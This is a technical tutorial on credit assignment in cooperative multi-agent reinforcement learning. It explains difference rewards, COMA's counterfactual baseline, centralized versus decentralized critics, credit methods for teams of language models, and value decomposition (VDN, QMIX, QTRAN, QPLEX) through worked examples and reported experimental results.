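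The weights in the average should be the probabilities with which the agent currently chooses each action. This is difficult because a new reward changes the agent's behaviour, which changes the weights used to define the reward. Wolpert and Tumer usually avoided this problem by using a fixed default instead of the average. Later methods train a neural network to estimate the average.

In a very small team, subtracting can add noise. Suppose agents 2 and 3 choose sites at random while agent 1 stays at A. The standard deviation of the team reward G is about 3, and that of D₁ is about 5, because D₁ is either 0 or 10 depending on whether anyone else is at A. Subtracting becomes an advantage as the team grows, because a hundred more agents at other sites would make G much noisier and leave D₁ unchanged.

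Even with a factored reward, the team reward can fall when several agents move at once. Agents 1 and 2 both earn 0 at A, and each would earn 4 by moving to C alone. If both move, nobody covers A and the team reward falls from 16 to 10. The difference reward also doesn't help copies without identifiers act differently when they have the same observations.

### The bar problem

Early evidence came from a puzzle that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994, about people who enjoy a bar only when it is not too crowded. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, gave 168 agents a choice of seven nights each week. A night with y visitors added

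$$y\,e^{-y/6}$$

to the team reward, which is highest at six visitors. There were four times as many agents as the seven nights could comfortably hold. The best plan was therefore to sacrifice one night: six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 all on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2.

Each agent kept a running estimate of the reward it got from each night and picked nights at random, favouring those with higher estimates. Its choices became less random over time. Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards using this same learning rule: the team reward, an equal share of the night's value, and the difference reward with staying at home as the default.

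In a typical example after 2,000 weeks, the team earned 13.05 with difference rewards, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with equal shares. Over 50 runs, agents trained on the team reward took 6,500 weeks to reach the best plan, more than 30 times as long as with difference rewards. In a version where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as with difference rewards.

Equal shares failed for the same reason as in the site example. With equal shares, an agent in the best plan's crowd of 132 earns almost nothing. It would earn 0.31 by joining a night with six visitors, so it moves, even though the team loses 0.03. The agents ended up spread evenly over the week, about 24 per night, and every night was overcrowded. Under the difference reward, the agent stays because the same move would earn it −0.03.

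Difference rewards also required less information here, because each agent's reward depended only on how many had come on its own night, whereas the team reward depends on attendance on all seven. The learners were very simple and observed only their own past rewards, so the experiment isolates the effect of the reward but provides little evidence about neural networks.

### The choice of default

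Any fixed default keeps the reward factored, but some defaults produce rewards that are much easier to learn from. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer tested this with 60 agents in six versions of the bar problem, in which each agent attended between one and six nights a week. They compared three defaults: attending no night, attending every night, and an "average" action that spreads the agent's attendance evenly over the week.

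The average default did well in all six versions. The default of attending no night did slightly worse when agents had to attend many nights. The default of attending every night did poorly when agents attended only a few, and caught up only when they attended six. Its subtracted term adds an imaginary visitor to every night the agent skipped, so the agent's reward also depends on the crowds on those nights.

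The average default approximates the aristocrat utility, which Tumer and Wolpert tested in another task. Each agent decided whether to include one imperfect measuring device, and the team had to choose a subset whose errors would cancel out. With 100 agents, the aristocrat utility gave the best results and the team reward did badly. As the number of devices rose to 1,000, only agents with the aristocrat utility benefited much from the extra choice, and their advantage over a simple search grew to up to a factor of twenty.

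### Replaying a wildfire

Computing a difference reward requires knowing what the team's reward would have been without the agent's action. The bar problem has a formula for this, but most tasks don't, so the designer needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and run again without that action.

In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a benchmark in which fire spreads at random over a 64 × 64 grid and eight agents try to contain it: four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. The agents share one network, and each sees the part of the map around it and a coarse summary of the fire. At every step, each agent chooses one of five moves and one of four suppression actions, such as wetting a cell or clearing its fuel. The team reward is minus the amount of new burning in that step.

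The simulator computes each agent's difference reward in three steps:

1. It moves the agents, applies all their treatments and advances the fire by one step.
2. It returns to the moment before the treatments, deletes agent *i*'s and advances the fire again with the same random draws.
3. It rewards agent *i* with the amount of burning that its treatment prevented.

In a test where the two runs used independent random draws instead of the same ones, the variance of the credit was 934 times as large. Almost 47% of the credits were negative, although treatments in this simulator can never increase burning.

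Moghaddasi trained the agents with MAPPO, the pooled update described earlier, and changed only the reward. The burn score measures how long cells burned, averaged over the map. On thirty new fires, the score was 26.6% with the team reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. The 95% interval for the improvement was 3.7 to 7.7 percentage points, and difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of runs with matching random seeds.

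A simpler per-agent reward, which counted the cells an agent treated on or next to the fire, reached 24.7%. It did worse than difference rewards in all eight paired comparisons, so individual feedback alone does not explain the gain. The simpler reward gives two agents credit for treating the same cell and rewards treatments that save nothing. A trained network that estimated each agent's credit without replay scored 27.0%, no better than the team reward.

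The advantage of difference rewards grew when Moghaddasi made the ground crews carry and refill their water and also let them start firelines (strips cleared to bare soil) from burned ground. The burn score was then 11.3% with difference rewards, 17.5% with the simpler per-agent reward and 21.2% with the team reward. Under an earlier set of rules, however, a scripted plan that used information about the whole fire beat the trained agents in two of five scenarios. One had several fires at once and the other had more aircraft, and the agents had not trained on either.

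Moghaddasi compared deleting the treatment with two other defaults: making the same move without treating anything, and standing still. All three gave the same immediate credit in all 256 cases.

Replay adds one simulated step per agent, so this team needs eight extra steps for each real one. The simulator must also be able to restore all relevant state, including water supplies, timers and the random number generator. A real forest fire can't be returned to an earlier state, so this method only works for training in simulation.

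### Effects that arrive later

Replaying a single step measures only what an action changes in that step. A fireline may stop the fire twenty steps after an agent clears it, but the agent gets no credit for that. When the later step is replayed, both versions start from a map that already contains the fireline, so its effect cancels out.

Movement is less of a problem because MAPPO counts later rewards towards earlier actions. A move earns no reward by itself, but an agent gets credit for approaching a fire that it then fights. On one fire that Moghaddasi selected in advance, ground crews trained with difference rewards favoured wetting burning cells directly, which brings an immediate reward.

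Replaying to the end of the episode would include the later effects, but chance events accumulate along the way and make the estimates noisy. For one trained team, even 256 replays of each action were too few to rank an agent's actions reliably.

Wolpert and Tumer constructed a case in which the reward favors the wrong choice because it ignores consequences. A leader picks night 0 or night 1, and two followers always go on the same night. The three earn 1 on night 1 and 0 on night 0. Suppose the reward table also has an entry of 2 for a combination that never occurs, with the leader on night 0 and the followers on night 1, and that the default is night 0.

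If the leader picks night 1 and the calculation replaces only the leader's action, the leader's difference reward is 1 − 2 = −1. If it picks night 0, its difference reward is 0, so it learns to choose the worse night. The earlier proof does not apply because the leader's choice now affects the followers' actions, which changes the subtracted term. Replacing all three agents' actions gives the correct difference reward for night 1, which is 1 − 0 = 1.

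In experiments with reward tables designed to cause this failure, the team's reward fell as the agents learned. At week 500, Wolpert and Tumer began replacing each agent's action along with the actions of the two agents whose attendance correlated most with its own. The team's reward then rose quickly to its maximum.

### Duplicated work and Shapley values

Two crews that treat the same cell in the same way each get a difference reward of zero, just as agents 1 and 2 do at site A. Zero is right for each agent separately, since either could leave without reducing the team's reward. But the zeros are misleading as an account of who produced the result, because the two agents together secured a site worth 10. The three difference rewards add up to 6, while the team earned 16.

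A related problem arises when a task needs several agents at once. If a heavy parcel needs two robots to carry it, a robot waiting beside it alone gets zero reward, the same as an idle one, so the reward doesn't encourage it to go there. Moghaddasi describes D++, a 2016 remedy that adds imaginary copies of the agent and measures how the team's score would change.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the whole reward among the agents. An agent's share is the average amount the reward rises when it joins the team, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Agent 1 adds 10 at site A if it joins before agent 2 and nothing if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 5. The three agents get 5, 5 and 6, which add up to the full reward of 16. Calculating these values exactly requires the reward for every possible subset of the team, or 1,024 subsets for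 ten agents, whereas difference rewards require one extra evaluation per agent.

Giving agents a share of the reward for duplicated work weakens their incentive to stop duplicating it. In the site example, the Shapley values are the equal shares in the table, so agent 1 prefers 5 at A to 4 at C. The Shapley values are also equal shares in the bar problem, because all the visitors on a night contribute in the same way. Equal shares gave the worst result of the three rewards in that problem.

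Adding the team reward can restore the incentive. If the two rewards are weighted equally, agent 1 would get 16 + 5 = 21 at A and 20 + 4 = 24 at C, so it would move to C. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses such a mixture to train teams of language models in which a planner directs several workers. Its reward combines the accuracy of the team's answer, a credit based on Shapley values and a score for tool use.

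Other work on language models uses the simpler subtraction. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with the result after removing one model, so a redundant model gets zero credit and a harmful one gets negative credit. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) tested how well different methods identify the turns that decided a team's result. On its strictest measure, difference rewards scored 0.40 and equal credit 0.39. The paper recommends difference rewards as the default and Shapley values where fairness matters most and there is enough compute. Because the gap is so small, equal credit remains a reasonable choice when extra evaluations take a lot of compute.

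## Centralized critics and counterfactual baselines

StarCraft cannot return to an earlier moment, so researchers cannot compute difference rewards by replaying the game with one agent's action changed. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) replaces the replay with a learned estimate. Its method, COMA, trains a centralized critic to predict the team's future reward, then uses the critic to estimate what the team would have earned if one agent had acted differently.

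### A critic for training only

COMA's critic estimates Q(s, **u**), the expected return if the agents take joint action **u** in state s and then continue with their current policies. Training repeats this cycle:

1. The agents play some episodes, and the simulator records states, observations, actions and rewards.
2. For each step, the algorithm computes a target from the rewards over the next few steps plus the critic's own estimate of the return after that.
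3. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target.
4. It uses the critic's estimates to update the policies.

Because the algorithm discards the critic after training, the critic's input can include any information available in the simulator. In COMA's StarCraft battles, each agent's policy received only information from within its unit's firing range. The critic received the position and type of every unit on the map, the health of the team's own units, and the other agents' actions.

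A critic network with one output per joint action would be impractical. For five agents with ten actions each, it would need 100,000 outputs. COMA's critic instead takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each of a single agent's actions. It therefore needs only ten outputs and computes all ten values in one forward pass.

### One agent's advantage

COMA scores agent *a* by its own advantage:

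$$A^a(s,\mathbf u)=Q(s,\mathbf u)-\sum_{u'}\pi^a(u'\mid\tau^a)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf u^{-a},u')\big).$$

Here τᵃ is the agent's history and **u**⁻ᵃ stands for the other agents' actions. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages the team's value over the agent's possible actions, weighted by their current probabilities. This has the same form as the aristocrat utility, but the values come from a learned critic. Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as computing a difference reward from a critic instead of a model of the environment.

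Suppose the critic estimates how many parcels two robots will deliver:

| | Robot B leaves the aisle clear | Robot B blocks the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A carries** | 10 | 4 |
| **Robot A waits** | 6 | 0 |

Robot A currently carries with probability 0.75, and robot B blocks the aisle half the time. If B leaves the aisle clear, A's baseline is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, so carrying has an advantage of +1 and waiting has an advantage of −3. If B blocks the aisle, the baseline falls to 3 but the advantages are the same, so B's choice doesn't affect A's learning signal.

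With the team's average value of 6 as the baseline instead, carrying scores +4 when the aisle is clear and −2 when it is blocked, so the update makes A less likely to carry whenever B gets in the way. If A's parameter is the log-odds of carrying, the mean gradient is 0.75 with either baseline or with none. The gradient's variance is 4.7 with no baseline, 2.4 with the team average and 0.75 with the counterfactual baseline.

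### Why the expected gradient stays the same

The earlier proof for baselines also applies here, because this baseline does not depend on the agent's own action. The agents choose their actions independently given their histories. If we fix the state, the histories and the other agents' actions, the baseline is therefore a constant b, and agent *a*'s action probabilities are unchanged. The baseline's average contribution to the policy gradient is then b∇1 = 0.

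In the example with a clear aisle, the baseline of 9 contributes 0.75 × 0.25 × 9 after carrying and 0.25 × (−0.75) × 9 after waiting, and these sum to zero. When agents share weights, the update includes one baseline term per agent, and each term is zero on average.

COMA's baseline depends on the agent's policy, which supplies the weights in the average, but the algorithm treats the baseline as a fixed number during each update. This avoids the circularity that led Wolpert and Tumer to use fixed defaults.

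With an accurate critic, COMA's updates point in the same direction on average as updates based on the plain team reward. The counterfactual baseline changes how noisy learning is, but the agents are still trained to raise the team's return, even though each has its own learning signal. They can still get stuck in a poor equilibrium.

The proof also requires that the other agents' actions do not depend on agent *a*'s current action. If robot B sees A's action before choosing its own, B's action carries information about A's, and the baseline can bias the gradient. The same problem can arise when language models work in sequence and a later model responds to an earlier one's output.

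### Errors in the critic

Even a large error in the counterfactual baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but an error in the advantage's other term, Q(s, **u**), can change it. Suppose robot A has rarely waited while the aisle was clear, and the critic estimates the value of waiting as 14 instead of 6. The baseline becomes 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 14 = 11, which gives carrying an advantage of −1 and waiting an advantage of +3, so the updates favour waiting, the worse action.

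An overestimate like this tends to correct itself, because robot A waits more often and the critic gets more data on waiting. An underestimate can last much longer, because it makes a good action rarer and leaves the critic with even less data about it. Foerster and colleagues kept their agents exploring partly at random. They initially spread half of each agent's probability evenly over all actions, then reduced this share to 2% over 750 episodes.

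Larger teams make the problem worse because most joint actions never occur in training, and the critic must extrapolate to them. The critic also learns from returns collected before the agents' latest updates, so it lags behind their policies. Replacing Q(s, **u**) with the observed return would remove the bias from critic error but bring back the noise from chance events and later actions.

### From COMA to PPO

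Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in four small StarCraft battles against the game's built-in opponent. All agents received the same reward, based mainly on damage dealt and taken, with bonuses for kills and for winning. The table gives average win percentages over 35 training runs. For independent critics, which each use only one agent's history and action, it shows the better of two variants.

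| Team | Independent critics | Centralized critic, team-average baseline | COMA | Scripted plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The third and fourth columns differ only in the baseline, so the counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points. Centralizing the critic made a larger difference in three of the four battles. In the mixed battle, however, COMA did worse than a script that made units advance and attack one enemy at a time.

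These results are now mainly of historical interest. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) cites a benchmark study in which COMA performed clearly worse than MADDPG, which gives each agent its own centralized critic, and QMIX, which builds the team's value from per-agent values. Yu and colleagues themselves tested two versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO). MAPPO, the pooled update described earlier, trains a value function on information from the whole team, while independent PPO (IPPO) gives the value function only local information. Both use the value function as a baseline during training, and neither estimates what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

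MAPPO and IPPO usually performed about equally well. Their median win rates were within four percentage points on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps. The exception was a battle of 27 marines against 30, which MAPPO won 93.8% of the time and IPPO 69.5%. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, MAPPO averaged 23.9 points out of 25 with two players and IPPO averaged 24.0. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0 and IPPO 20.8. MAPPO's centralized value function therefore helped most in some of the larger teams.

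MAPPO differs from COMA in many ways besides the baseline, including clipped updates and careful tuning, and Yu and colleagues did not test the two with only the baseline changed. PPO's success therefore does not show that counterfactual baselines are useless.

*On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) adapts COMA to teams whose members can die or join partway through an episode. An agent that sacrifices itself never receives the reward its teammates earn later, so it needs credit for events after its death. The usual solution keeps a placeholder for each dead agent until the episode ends. The paper's critic instead uses an attention layer, which accepts a varying number of inputs, and it outperformed the standard design on tasks with changing teams. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement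 Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) extends COMA by computing separate counterfactual credit for each of several team objectives. Its agents share one policy network, which takes an agent identifier as input.

### When a centralized critic does not help

There is a theoretical reason why IPPO can perform about as well as MAPPO. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao et al., 2021) challenged the belief that centralizing the critic always helps. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero et al., 2024) extended the analysis to critics that use the true state.

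If a centralized critic accurately estimates Q(**h**, **a**) from all agents' histories and actions, an accurate decentralized critic estimates its average from one agent's point of view:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb E\big[Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\mid h_i,a_i\big].$$

A policy whose only input is hᵢ cannot respond to the details that this average leaves out, so its expected gradient is the same with either critic.

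Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which each of two agents picks one of three actions:

| | Agent 1: first action | Agent 1: second action | Agent 1: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: first action** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: second action** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: third action** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1's three actions earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average, and agent 2's earn −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore shift towards the third action. A centralized critic can represent the value of 11, but each agent's update still averages over its partner's current behaviour. In experiments with 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on the third action and earned 5, while a single controller choosing both actions always earned 11. The agents' result is not an equilibrium, since agent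 2 could earn 6 by switching to its second action, but presumably the agents had almost stopped trying other actions by then.

A centralized critic can also make the gradient noisier. In another of Lyu and colleagues' games, one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn 0. If the second agent chooses at random, a decentralized critic always assigns cereal a value of 1.5, while a centralized critic assigns it 3 or 0, depending on the drink. Cereal has the higher average value under both critics, but the centralized critic's values vary more.

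COMA's baseline removes only part of this extra noise. If the first agent also chooses at random, cereal has an advantage of +1.5 with milk and −0.5 with vodka, whereas a decentralized critic would give it +0.5 with either drink. Some noise remains because the better food depends on the drink. In the warehouse example, the baseline removed all of B's influence because carrying was worth four extra parcels whatever B did.

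These results assume accurate critics, which helps explain why centralized critics did much better in Foerster and colleagues' experiments. A decentralized critic must average over partners whose actions it does not receive and whose policies keep changing, so it is usually harder to train. Lyu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between critic error and noise in the policy updates. On most of their benchmarks, the two kinds of critic performed about equally well when both used histories. Centralized critics were less stable in some navigation tasks, and in a task where agents must catch a moving target together, they fell further behind decentralized critics on a larger grid.

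Critics that receive the state but not the agents' histories have a more serious problem. In the Dec-Tiger game, two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. They can open a door or take a penalty to listen, and each listening agent hears the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose both agents listen twice and then open the more promising door. After both have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door earns about 20 on average. But a state-only critic assigns another round of listening a value of −18.2, whatever the agents have heard and wherever the tiger is. It averages over teams that have gathered information and teams that haven't, so its estimates don't reflect the value of that information, which biases the policy gradient.

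When the true state is available, COMA's original formulation uses a critic of this type, Q(s, **u**). Amato calls this incorrect. The baseline still contributes zero to the policy gradient on average, but Q(s, **u**) may be the wrong value for policies that act on the agents' histories. COMA's convergence proof therefore holds only when the agents can observe the full state.

In practice, the bias is often small. State-only critics gave COMA its best overall results in StarCraft, where distant units rarely affect what an agent should do. In a game where two agents push a box to a near target worth 10 or a far one worth 100, agents trained with the biased critic reached the far target, while those trained with unbiased critics went to the near one. The bias helped there by luck, so the result is not a reason to prefer it. Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the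 histories. In theory, this adds variance but no bias, and it often worked best in their experiments.

### Removing a model from a team

The same formalism applies to teams of language models. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026), each model's action is a whole response, and its history consists of its prompts, the messages it has received and its earlier outputs. There are so many possible responses that a critic over joint actions is hard to train. Two methods from 2026 estimate counterfactual credit without such a critic.

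*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, or CCPO, trains pairs of models on mathematics problems. A "Thinker" writes out some reasoning, and a "Solver" reads it and gives the final answer. The counterfactual is the Solver's result without the Thinker's text. For each problem, the system samples four joint attempts and four in which the Solver works alone. The Thinker's credit is

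$$\Delta=R_{\text{joint}}-R_{\text{solo}}.$$

The solo answers do not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so by COMA's argument, subtracting their score leaves the Thinker's expected gradient unchanged. The researchers then rescale the difference and limit its size, but the simple proof does not cover these steps.

The Solver has no counterfactual of this kind because removing it would leave no answer. It learns from a weighted mix of the joint and solo scores, with more weight on the joint score if the Thinker has helped in the past.

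The comparison method gives both models the same final reward and trains them with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after GRPO training in both cases. MATH500 resembles the training problems, while AMC23 is a separate set of competition problems.

| Base model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
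|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The evidence that CCPO improves accuracy is weak. Its MATH500 gains of 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points amount to 5 to 11 problems out of 500, and each gain comes from a single training run. CCPO also used extra attempts and evaluations. With another training algorithm and the model OLMo 3 7B, it scored 84.4% on MATH500, below the 87.0% from a shared reward.

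Theory also gives a reason to expect only a modest gain. The paper's variance analysis compares CCPO with using no baseline, but GRPO already subtracts a group average. Compared with subtracting that average, subtracting a separately sampled solo result adds noise to the Thinker's signal. If the Solver alone is right half the time, the extra variance is 0.25. Any improvement may come from the rescaling or the Solver's different reward rather than from a more precise measure of the Thinker's contribution.

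The Solvers did learn to use the Thinker's text. Removing that text after CCPO training lowered MATH500 accuracy for all three models tested, by 4.6 percentage points for the smallest and by 1.4 and 1.6 for the others.

### Credit in a longer sequence

CCPO's counterfactual only works if the remaining models can still produce an answer. *COSAC* handles longer sequences in which each agent reads the earlier agents' outputs. Holding the later agents' actions fixed, as COMA does, would be a mistake here because they depend on the action in question. COSAC holds only the earlier actions fixed:

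$$A_k=\mathbb E[R\mid a_1,\ldots,a_k]-\mathbb E[R\mid a_1,\ldots,a_{k-1}].$$

The second term averages over what agent *k* might have done and how the later agents would have responded. For example, if plans like the one a planner just wrote lead to a correct program 80% of the time, and its plans on average do so 60% of the time, the planner's credit is +0.2.

To estimate these averages, COSAC first fits a regression that predicts the team reward from the type of action each agent took. It then samples alternative actions and responses from the current policies and scores them with the regression, so it needs no extra evaluations of the real reward. To sort free-form text into types, it converts each output into a vector and groups similar vectors.

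The regression replaces the critic as a source of bias. Its simplest form adds up one term per agent, so it cannot represent a reward that depends on a combination of actions. In a game where two agents earn +1 if their choices are both odd or both even and −1 otherwise, agents trained with this form of COSAC learned more slowly than agents trained on a shared reward. The average shortfall from the best reward was 0.144 with COSAC and 0.104 with the shared reward. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced COSAC's shortfall to 0.084, but the number of these terms grows quickly with team size.

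The COSAC paper also compares its method with MA-GRPO, which gives every agent the same final reward, on two language-model tasks. In the first, four small models answered ten science questions in turn, and separate credit was more useful when they had to agree. When the reward depended on reaching a correct consensus, the average reward over training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with MA-GRPO, and the final rewards were 0.910 and 0.838. When the reward depended on how many agents were individually correct, the final reward was 0.903 with COSAC and 0.922 with MA-GRPO.

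In the second task, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer wrote short Python programs. The reward was the share of unit tests that the final program passed. Over ten programming tasks, the average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with the shared reward, so COSAC cut the shortfall from a perfect score by 61%. One task accounted for 81% of the gain, and without it the cut was 24%. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so COSAC's main benefit was faster learning. Both experiments measured rewards only on the training tasks, so they don't show whether COSAC would improve results on new ones.

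## Splitting the team's value among the agents

The simplest form of COSAC's regression models the team reward as a sum of one term per agent. Value decomposition does something similar with neural networks, but the agents also use their terms to choose actions, so they need no separate policy networks. Each agent *i* has an action-value function Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) that scores its possible actions given its history, and the agent picks the highest-scoring action. During training, another function combines these scores into Q(**h**, **a**), an estimate of the team's return.

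The individual choices must add up to the best team choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition Individual-Global-Max (IGM):

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf a}Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \ldots,\ \arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big).$$

If the condition holds, the agents can act separately and still take the joint action with the highest estimated value. The condition also reduces the computation needed for training, during which the algorithm must repeatedly find the best joint action. With five agents and ten actions each, it compares 50 individual scores instead of 100,000 joint actions.

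### VDN adds the agents' values

The simplest way to meet the condition is to add the scores up. Sunehag and colleagues did this in value-decomposition networks, or VDN. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play episodes. Each usually picks its highest-scoring action, but explores by picking a random action with a small probability ε.
2. For each recorded step, the algorithm adds up the scores of the actions that the agents took.
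3. It computes a target, which is the team reward plus the discounted sum of every agent's highest score at the next step.
4. It adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared difference

$$\Big(r+\gamma\sum_i\max_{a_i'}Q_i(h_i',a_i')-\sum_iQ_i(h_i,a_i)\Big)^2.$$

VDN assigns credit by fitting the sum of the agents' scores to the team's value. In the earlier warehouse table, robot A added 4 parcels by carrying and robot B added 6 by leaving the aisle clear. VDN can represent this exactly by scoring those actions 4 and 6 and the alternatives 0. B's score then accounts for the effect of B's choice, which would otherwise be noise in A's learning signal. However, the scores do not predict any agent's own return, because adding 100 to all of A's scores and subtracting 100 from all of B's would change neither the sum nor the choices.

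Sunehag and colleagues compared VDN with independent learners and with a single centralized controller in two-player mazes, where each agent saw only a small area around itself. VDN did much better than both, especially when the agents shared weights and received role identifiers.

### QMIX allows other combinations

Like COSAC's simplest regression, a sum misses the effects of combined actions. QMIX replaces it with a mixing network, which can combine the scores in any way as long as raising one agent's score never lowers the team's value:

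$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

When each agent picks its highest-scoring action, no other choice can then raise the team's value, so the consistency condition holds.

The mixing network meets this requirement because its weights are never negative. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes hypernetworks that generate these weights from the true state and take their absolute values. The state can therefore affect the team's value in any direction, and an agent's score can matter more in some states than in others. After training, the agents act without the mixing network.

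A two-step game from *QMIX* (2018) shows what this adds. Agent 1's first choice decides which game the agents play next. One game gives a team reward of 7 whatever they do. The other gives 8 if both agents pick their second action, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The highest possible reward is therefore 8.

If the agents explore uniformly, the best additive fit gives each cell its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. For the cell worth 8, that is 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5. VDN learned a value of 6.51 for this cell, so agents trained with it chose the game with a guaranteed payoff of 7. QMIX learned 8.00, and its agents chose the game with the payoff of 8.

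### Why agents avoid the best action

QMIX can also settle for too little. Son and colleagues give this game, in which both agents receive the number in the cell:

| | Agent 2: first action | Agent 2: second action | Agent 2: third action | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: first action** | 8 | −12 | −12 | −5.33 |
| **Agent 1: second action** | −12 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| **Agent 1: third action** | −12 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

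Under uniform exploration, the additive fit ranks each agent's actions by these averages. The first action ranks lowest, so both agents avoid it and earn 0 instead of 8. The overall average is −4.44, so the fitted value when both agents pick the first action is −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22.

Son and colleagues trained both methods on 20,000 steps of random play, with similar results:

| Joint action | True reward | Additive fit | Trained VDN | Trained QMIX |
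|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick the first action | 8 | −6.22 | −5.42 | −8.08 |
| Only one picks it | −12 | −4.89 | −4.70 to −3.87 | −8.08 |
| Neither picks it | 0 | −3.56 | −3.63 to −3.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The first action is a bad choice with a partner who acts at random. If the partner picks it with probability p, the first action earns

$$8p-12(1-p)=20p-12$$

on average, while either alternative earns −12p. The first action is better only if p is above 3/8. A partner who explores uniformly picks it a third of the time, which is just too rarely.

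The agents' preference for safer actions then reinforces itself. Once both prefer another action, they pick the first only when exploring. If each explores on 5% of steps, p falls to 1/60, and both pick the first action together about once in 3,600 steps. Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralization. Each agent has learned to protect the team from its partner's mistakes, even though both have the same goal. The agents in the Climb Game settled on the third action for a similar reason.

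Larger tasks can produce the same behaviour. Son and colleagues trained predators that earned a team reward of 1 if at least two caught a prey together and a penalty if one caught it alone. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or 1.5, VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, blame QMIX's failures on giving errors on all joint actions equal weight. Their example is the three-action game, but equal weights don't force the wrong choice there. A mixing network could assign 8 when both agents pick the first action and −6 otherwise, for a total squared error of 288. The values QMIX learned have an error of about 320, so training settled on a worse fit.

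The explanation does apply to a harder version that Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) tested in *QPLEX*, in which the agents earn 6 if both pick the second action or both pick the third. Any monotonic fit that ranks the first action highest for both agents has an error of at least 486. One that ranks it lowest can have an error as low as 344, so a fit that is more accurate overall can lead to a worse choice.

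### Richer decompositions

Weighted QMIX gives more weight to errors on good joint actions. The agents need an accurate value for the best joint action, but the other values only need to be lower. Rashid and colleagues prove that if all other joint actions have a small enough weight, the best fit ranks the best joint action first. Since the best joint action is unknown, a practical version gives full weight to every joint action that the current fit undervalues. It also trains a second, unrestricted network to provide the targets. The proof assumes that the agents observe the full state and that the fit is exact.

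QTRAN keeps the sum but no longer requires it to equal the team's value for every joint action. It trains a separate, unrestricted estimate of the team's value. When the agents observe the full state, the sum must match this estimate for the joint action in which each agent takes its highest-scoring action, and must be at least as high as the estimate for every other joint action. In the three-action game, QTRAN learned scores of 3.84 and 4.16 for the two agents' first actions, which add up to the correct value of 8. When only agent 1 picked the first action, the sum was about 6.1 instead of −12. This error doesn't change which actions the agents choose, because 6.1 is still less than 8.

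QPLEX builds the consistency condition into the network. It splits each agent's score into Vᵢ, its highest score, and Aᵢ, the amount by which the chosen action falls short of it. Leaving out a step that adjusts the scores using all the agents' information, the team's value is

$$Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=\sum_iV_i+\sum_i\lambda_i(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\,A_i,\qquad \lambda_i>0.$$

Each Aᵢ is zero for the agent's best action and negative for the others, so the team's value is highest when every agent picks its best action. The weights λᵢ can depend on the whole joint action, which lets QPLEX represent any team value that meets the consistency condition.

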